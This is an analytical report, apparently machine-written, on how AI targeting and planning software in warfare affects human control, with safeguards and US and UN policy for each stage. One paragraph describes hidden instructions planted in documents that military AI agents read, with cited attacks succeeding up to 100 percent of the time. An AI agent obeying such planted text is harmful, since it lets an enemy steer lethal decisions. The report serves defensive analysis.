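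The ministry is promoting its own product and gives no false-alarm rate. This matters because software that marked every vehicle in every video would find 100 percent of enemy equipment. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His figure and the ministry's may refer to different software, since recognizing a tank in video is a different task from guiding a drone onto it.

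The reported gain in speed is large. Coordinating artillery fire by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. AI can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend searching images. The ministry does not report how long a person now takes to approve an attack.

| | Maven Smart System | Lavender and the Gospel, as reported in 2024 | Avengers in Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: radar, images, communications | High: intelligence on people and sites | High: video streams |
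| Information analysis | High: detects objects and merges sources | High: rates people's links to Hamas | High: recognizes equipment |
| Target nomination | Yes, according to press reports; Central Command disputes it | Yes; the Israeli military disputes it for people | Detects targets; other algorithms set priorities |
| Decision selection | Levels 2 to 4; level 5 if a click sends the order | Level 4 | Probably level 3 or 4 for choosing a weapon |
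| Action implementation | Crews and guided weapons | Crews and guided weapons | Crews and drones |
| What the reviewer sees | One combined picture; access to raw data unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reported time per target | None | 20 seconds, from one source | None |

### From one target to a whole plan

Choosing a target is a small part of running a campaign. Defense One lists six steps in American target planning. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer explains the consequences of the strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. Somebody can notice a problem at each step. Software that drafts a complete plan does much of this work before the commander looks at anything.

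Soldiers call such a plan a "course of action". Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a proposal by South Korean defence researchers, divides planning into four steps that software could take over:

1. Mission analysis works out the goal, the limits and the available forces. A language model reads the plan from headquarters, while other software combines maps, images and reports to predict what the enemy will do.
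2. Development produces several plans that could achieve the goal.
3. Analysis tests each plan in a wargame, a simulated battle against the predicted enemy.
4. Decision selects the plan that best balances success and risk.

The first step belongs to acquisition and analysis, and the other three mostly to decision selection. But the steps depend on one another. Park and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction of the enemy's behaviour can ruin the plans that follow, and a simple scoring rule shows how this happens. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the enemy follows plan $j$, and $V(a,j)$ the number of points that our plan $a$ earns against it in the wargame. The expected score is

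$S(a)=\sum_j p_jV(a,j)$.

Suppose that an army has to cross a river, and the enemy may either defend the bridge or withdraw:

| Plan | Points if the enemy defends | Points if the enemy withdraws | Score at a 30% chance of defence | Score at a 70% chance of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross by the bridge | 40 | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| Cross by the ford | 70 | 60 | 63 | 67 |
| Wait a day | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

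The bridge ranks first at 30 percent, the ford ranks first at 70, and they tie at 50. If the software shows only the top plan, that one number from the analysis stage can change which plan the commander sees. If it shows the top two, it leaves out waiting at both 30 and 70 percent. The scoring rule also contains a judgement about risk. A cautious commander who ranked plans by their worst result would choose the ford whatever the percentage.

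Somebody also has to decide how a planning system scores plans. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, argues that current targeting systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves open whether more strikes bring victory. By July 2026 Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. A planning system that scored plans by the number of targets destroyed could repeat this error across a whole campaign.

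A commander who approves a plan also approves far more choices than one who approves a target. If a plan involves ten choices with three options each, there are 59,049 possible plans, and a short list of three shows the commander one in every 19,683. Human staffs also leave out nearly all the possibilities, but the commander can talk to them while they work. Once the short list is ready, the commander may not know which of the ten choices were hard to decide.

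The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of targets in a plan. If a plan has 40 strikes, each target file has a 98 percent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, an officer who approves the plan with one signature has about a 55 percent chance ($1 - 0.98^{40}$) of approving at least one wrong target. Reviewing the 40 files separately could catch such errors, but would use some of the time the software saved. The chance of error may also depend on how many programs handle each file. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, says that military systems chain together several algorithms, each with its own flaws, and that these flaws feed into one another.

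Newer designs use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating program splits a commander's request into tasks for specialized agents, which query databases and sensors, estimate threats and suggest responses. The agents rank targets by criteria the command sets in advance and must show the evidence for each recommendation. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect a weapon before it can proceed.

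That final stop keeps the design at level 5 or below for weapons, but the agents have already chosen which databases to search and which findings to pass on. The agents can also be vulnerable to hidden instructions. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on groups of communicating agents succeeded up to 100 percent of the time without adequate safeguards. An enemy who planted such an instruction in a document the agents read could influence the decision through the acquisition stage.

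Both designs are proposals rather than tested systems, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature such systems are. Armed forces are buying them nonetheless. Britain announced its targeting and decision-support system ASGARD in October 2024, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, and NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Madison and colleagues expect such software to let commanders make more and better decisions. They also describe a check that armies already use, in which subordinate commanders restate the mission and explain how they will carry it out. A fluent explanation written by a language model does not show that the people who will fight have understood the plan.

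### Has AI support made strikes more accurate or less harmful?

AI has found things that people missed. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid, one of Maven's early algorithms detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections at the time were wrong.

Better detection can also lead to a wrongful attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, an agricultural labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were friends driving home from work. The US military rejected the claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's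 account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people misjudged who was in it, a mistake they might not have made without the detection.

Supporters make a reasonable case that AI could save civilians. A 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which did not use Maven, killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later argued that AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved them. That may be true, since software could notice a child whom a tired analyst overlooks. But it is a guess about one strike, and it doesn't show how many other strikes the same software would have made possible.

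The longest record comes from Somalia, where US forces started using Maven in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven was introduced, but Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* points out that changes in US policy contributed to the rise. Totals alone cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effect of policy. If an army went from 20 strikes and 10 civilian deaths in one year to 60 strikes and 20 deaths in the next, deaths per strike would fall while total deaths doubled. Whether AI reduced harm would depend on how many of the 40 extra strikes it made possible.

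Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest danger is failing to check the results afterwards. In Lewis's experience, civilians often died because nobody challenged a false assumption, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistake faster. Lewis added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

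### What cannot be scored from public evidence

Some of the missing information may not exist even inside the armed forces. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars asked whether AI had played a part, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the AI-assisted strikes.

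Without that link, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the targeting technology. The link's absence is surprising because the agency that adopted Project Maven already puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. Including that label in strike records would at least show which strikes to compare.

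Override rates are also secret. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in 38 days, but it did not report how many the software proposed. If every strike began as a proposal from Maven, officers would have refused about 4 percent of proposals if there were 13,500 and about 90 percent if there were 130,000. Braga and colleagues propose measuring both the override rate and the time to approval in a simulated exercise, so an armed force could collect these numbers.

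The officer's access to raw data is the least documented part of each profile. Public accounts do not establish whether an officer using Maven can open the original satellite photo, see its date, look at the objects the software rejected or find reports that contradict its label. The software highlights information if the officer can easily do all this and has time to. Otherwise it filters information, and an officer could approve a strike on a school without ever seeing the painted playground in a newer photo.

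## Which limits and safeguards have been proposed for each stage?

Most proposed limits on military AI apply when a person approves or stops an attack. An officer who never sees a newer photo of a school needs an earlier safeguard, at the sensing or assessment stage. Researchers have tested safeguards that could protect these earlier stages, but mostly on students, pilots and other volunteers rather than on officers choosing targets. Nearly all of these safeguards take time or cause an army to miss some real targets.

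### Scales written for weapons

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey adapts research on levels of automation into a five-level scale for weapons. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on automated weapons. The labels L1 to L5 distinguish these levels from those of the ten-level scale.

| Level | Who does what | Nearest of the ten levels | Sharkey's verdict |
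|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| L2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | 2 or 3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | 5 | Unacceptable |
| L4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| L5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

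The verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic reasoning, which works well for riding a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning, which suits a diplomatic decision but is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. People under pressure fall back on fast reasoning, so they resolve ambiguities without noticing them and ignore evidence that isn't in view. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats.

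Sharkey rejects L3 because people tend to accept a single suggestion, and cites Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles as evidence. L4 has the further problem that an attack goes ahead unless someone objects, which undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

The proposal to forbid L3 is the most contentious, since armed forces usually offer that arrangement as proof of human control. The evidence for forbidding it is mixed. The large Israeli experiment found no automation bias, while in the battlefield-map experiment a wrongly ordered list misled people much as a single wrong recommendation did, which suggests that L2 and L3 differ little. Sharkey warns that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list. Sharkey blames the Patriot shootdowns on the short time for a veto, but in the British account the crew that hit the Tornado chose to launch, which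 is L3.

Like the ten levels, these five mostly describe the decision stage. A system that shows an officer all 240 vehicles in a district and one that shows only the 18 it has flagged could both be L2. Sharkey partly fills this gap with five conditions for meaningful control. A commander should be fully aware of the target area when the attack starts, be able to notice changes since the planning, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and be able to call off the attack quickly. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out most long-range strikes, because nobody is fully aware of a town 300 kilometres away. It is more practical to require specific information, such as a photo taken this month.

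### Different levels for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that any single level of human control required for all weapons will be too loose for some or too strict for others. Such a requirement would, however, be simple to write into a treaty.

The Dutch "wider loop" is an example of a loose formula, under which people exercise enough control if they plan the attack properly. Roorda's argument about the tank-hunting platform has the same structure. A loose formula may work for a bridge whose position is known, but it provides little control over attacks on targets that appear after the plan is finished, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained once people have released it among civilians. A strict formula would treat a gun that shoots down incoming shells like a drone that hunts people in a city. It could forbid Iron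 Dome or the Phalanx gun on US warships, though the use of these systems has drawn little objection.

Amoroso and Tamburrini start instead from three things that human control should achieve. A person should be able to prevent unlawful harm when the machine fails, someone should be accountable afterwards, and a moral agent rather than a machine should make decisions about life and death. From these they derive a default and a way to make exceptions. The default is L1 or L2. States may agree on exceptions, each in the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the required level:

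- If a weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, L4 may be enough.
- If people chose a fixed target during planning, L3 may be enough.
- If the weapon searches for new targets in a simple environment, L3 may be enough once a person confirms that no civilians are there.
- If the weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm, the rule should lean towards L1 or L2.

L5 is never acceptable under this scheme.

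An early version of the British Brimstone missile searched for vehicles by itself within an area that an operator had marked. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person pick out the target with a laser.

The scheme is more practical than a single formula, but its second exception now looks weak. It relaxes control over planned targets on the grounds that humans have already made the decision. The school in Minab was a planned target, and according to reports on the Pentagon's review, software had recommended it. If planners mostly accept the software's list and the officer on the day only confirms that nothing has changed, no person may ever have examined the target independently. A rule for planned targets would have to cover how they got onto the list. The default has a similar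 weakness, because a filtered list still counts as L2.

### Sensing: raw data and a second source

Giving reviewers access to the raw data is the most direct remedy for a filter's mistakes. Such access may explain why the information aid did so little harm in the battlefield-map experiment. But few people will open hundreds of rejected files to look for a mistake. Access helps more if the software directs people to the doubtful cases, as in the old US Army experiment. For a labeled building, the display could show the date of each photo and any report that contradicts the label.

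A second source can catch errors that are invisible in the first. Take the earlier example of 100 hostile and 900 harmless objects, where the software flags 90 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. Suppose that a second source is equally good and makes its mistakes independently:

| Rule | Hostile objects flagged | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 90 | 45 |
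| Both sources must agree | 81 | About 2 |
| Either source is enough | 99 | About 88 |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the false flags but misses nine more hostile objects. That trade-off is good when an army is looking for parked launchers, but perhaps terrible when missiles are approaching a ship.

The calculation holds only if the sources are independent. Two programs that read the same outdated database will make the same mistake about the school. NORAD's officers had an independent source during the false alarms, but the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that people who control a machine remotely perceive it only through an interface. For them, a useful second source might be a radio call to a patrol, because it does not pass through the same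 interface.

### Assessment: stated uncertainty and judging first

Software can show a confidence level with each label. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 pilots in a flight simulator, using an aid that gave advice about ice forming on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall accuracy, and the other half also saw its confidence level from moment to moment. The pilots who saw the confidence level had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

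A confidence display is easy to add, but it helps only if the scores are accurate. If a classifier labels snow-covered tractors as military vehicles with a score of 0.95, displaying the score will make the officer more likely to believe the error. Engineers would have to check the scores against known cases from the same region and season, and that check can become out of date when enemies change their camouflage.

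Another safeguard is to have people give their own judgement before they see the computer's. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), about 200 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led participants to accept wrong advice less often than when they were shown the recommendation with an explanation. The designs that reduced this most got the worst ratings from participants, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

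Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, but the aircraft experiment at West Point also had cadets answer before they saw any advice. They rarely switched to a wrong answer. Because all the participants answered first, the experiment cannot show how much doing so helped.

Judging first takes time. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag instead of four, they review 108 in a nine-hour shift instead of 135.

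If the queue contains only objects that the software has flagged, reviewers already know the software's answer for each one. They can judge independently only if the queue also contains objects that the software rejected. Mixing in one rejected object for every flagged one would hide the answer and might uncover some missed targets, but it would roughly halve the number of flags that each reviewer could handle. A headquarters that doesn't have enough reviewers for this could do it for a sample, or only for objects that scored close to the threshold.

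### Planted errors as a safeguard

Testers plant errors to measure how well reviewers work, but planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. As targeting software improves and its mistakes become rarer, reviewers could likewise miss a larger share of them.

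If software makes 1,000 proposals and 10 are wrong, planting another 100 wrong ones raises the share of errors from 1 to 10 percent. Reviewers who behaved like the people in the experiment would then miss between one and two of the 10 real errors instead of three, but would have 10 percent more proposals to review. Later research by Wolfe's group suggests that frequent targets mostly make people more willing to report one, so these reviewers would probably also reject more correct proposals.

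Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Practice on obvious failures might not have helped the people who misread silent defects in the coding experiment. Putting false targets into a live queue is dangerous. Test data caused the NORAD alarm of 1979, and a planted target that lost its label could lead to a real attack. Separate hardware, or a technical block on sending planted targets to a weapon, would reduce that risk. Planting errors only in recorded cases is safer but less realistic.

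### Decision: options, reasons and time

Offering several options moves a system from L3 to L2, but this helps only if the options differ in ways that matter. A list of three ways to bomb a convoy omits the option of having ground troops stop it at a checkpoint. Planners could therefore require at least one option that uses no weapons and one that involves waiting. Showing the options in no particular order would avoid steering people toward the top-ranked one, but it would also discard useful information when the software's ranking is good. The delivery-drone experiment suggests that people may not notice when a list is too short.

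The value of explaining a system's output to operators is harder to assess. Explanations reportedly helped in the Israeli study, but in the experiment with ingredients they worked less well than the stricter designs. Puscas expects dashboards that explain an AI system's output to make the system more transparent, but warns that they also complicate the operator's job in ways that can weaken control. Systems that keep learning after delivery are a particular problem because an operator's understanding of how the software works can become outdated without any visible change.

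A list of evidence against the proposal may be more useful than a fluent argument for it. An officer who reads "hot engine, long cargo bed, no weapon seen, parked beside a dairy" can check each item. Liebhaber and Feher recommended a similar display for air defence crews, with a full list of cues.

A minimum review time per case is the simplest safeguard to specify, but probably the one that adds most to staffing or delay. The exercises with Maven aimed at 1,000 decisions an hour. If each decision took five minutes, that would require at least 84 reviewers working at once, compared with the 20 soldiers in the exercise. An army could instead keep 20 soldiers and make 240 decisions an hour. Either choice would lose much of the labour saving that the army bought the software to achieve. A minimum time also does not ensure careful review, because a bored reviewer can wait five minutes and then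 press "accept".

### Release: a deliberate act and a working abort

A single "accept" button makes it easy to approve an attack without thinking. Requiring a task specific to each target would make that harder. For example, the reviewing officer might have to mark the building on an unlabelled photo, and the system would stop if the mark did not match the proposed coordinates. This could catch a mix-up between two buildings, but it would not have helped at Minab, where everyone would have marked the same school.

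The Patriot batteries in 2003 required a deliberate last step before firing, but the director who took it did not mean to fire. A last step is a safeguard only if the person taking it knows it is the last one, so the same switch should never be used for both an order to prepare and an order to fire. Even a well-designed step becomes less effective with repetition, an effect the 2000 model also includes.

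The ability to abort lets people use information that arrives after launch, and Sharkey makes it a condition of human control. But someone has to keep watching, recognize the problem and give the order before impact, and in the Gettysburg case the order to cease fire came minutes too late.

Designers also have to choose what the weapon does when it loses its radio link. If it continues the attack, operators can't abort it while the link is jammed. If it abandons the attack, an enemy can defeat every missile by jamming it. Abandoning the attack protects civilians better, but an army will be reluctant to choose that option.

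### Which stages official rules reach

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before use in the field.

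Four groups of weapons can skip this senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that are not intended to operate autonomously. The second defends crewed ships or occupied bases, under an operator's supervision, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The third defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, also under supervision. The fourth uses only non-lethal force without physical impact, such as jamming. The last three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. A crew can apply that limit properly only if the software can tell an incoming missile from a crewed jet at the assessment stage.

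In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of this policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the bill's requirements. The table sorts the provisions of the policy and the bill by stage.

| Stage | 2023 directive, for weapon systems | 2026 Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Data sources that staff can understand and audit | Adequate monitoring data for controllers |
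| Information analysis | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Similar tests; records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Decision selection | "Appropriate" human judgement; an interface that trained operators can readily understand | Supervision by human operators |
| Action implementation | Limits on time and area; clear ways to deactivate functions | Means to intervene or stop; fail-safe manual control |

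The directive's text covers all four stages but excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which could plausibly include software that only sends a ranked list to an officer. Even if such software counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, changing it from highlighting to filtering would not trigger a senior review, though the ordinary testing rules would apply. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, would close this gap by treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes much of the problem to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

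On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and, separately, from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He also raised the concern that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians so that the host country would expel American forces.

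The Senate bill's records of target selection would help investigators find out whether software had proposed a particular strike. US Central Command could not establish this for the strike that killed al-Rawi. The bill would also set up a collection of failures and near misses, which would correct some of the bias in a historical record made up mostly of cases in which somebody fired. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check the systems, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill's passage was uncertain, and the House version was less specific.

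The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not restrict AI in the early stages. It omits another senator's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so a president could make the final decision without AI, as the bill requires, from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

International talks also concentrate on the later stages. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group discusses lethal autonomous weapons, which most participants in the debate define as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Puscas explains that software is not autonomous in this sense if it identifies a target but leaves the attack to a person, even if some of its functions are autonomous.

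On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to start developing rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarizing a report in the Guardian, describes a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. More than 100 states had wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for treaty negotiations within a year. All 128 members had to agree, so a single objection could block this. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the outcome to Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. The talks will continue until 2028.

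An agreement could affect the early stages if states defined human control broadly enough. Requiring the person who approves an attack to have access to the underlying data would cover decision-support software, while requiring only that a person approve the attack would not. The usual definition suggests the second kind of rule.

### The case against more human steps

Critics of these safeguards can point out that people also die when a defence responds too slowly. If ten missiles will reach a base in 60 seconds and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only four, and the other six get through unless the system fires by itself. The Air Force took a similar risk when it required specific permission for every Patriot engagement in 2003.

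Human review removes some errors and adds others. In the factory experiments, the less accurate students made results worse when they overruled the better aid. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 proposals are correct, and a reviewer catches eight of the ten wrong ones but also refuses 5 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer prevents eight wrongful attacks and blocks about 50 justified ones, so the review is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is more than about six times as bad as a missed target. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a truck that might be a launcher and can be checked again tomorrow, but they might not accept it for a missile heading towards a crowded barracks.

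These are good reasons for automatic defence against missiles, which Amoroso and Tamburrini and the US directive all allow. They are much weaker reasons for hurrying a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years. The deadline for such a strike usually comes from the commander's plan rather than the target, so the commander can extend it. Moving targets fall in between. A rocket launcher may drive away in ten minutes, which leaves time for a second look at the video but not for a new satellite photo.

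People can still exercise control before an attack when there is no time for review during it. Puscas lists limits on a weapon's targets and where it operates, as well as human supervision during use. The Patriot crew had one minute to decide about the Tornado, but the Army could have narrowed the system's missile criteria and loaded the missing identification codes before the aircraft flew home.
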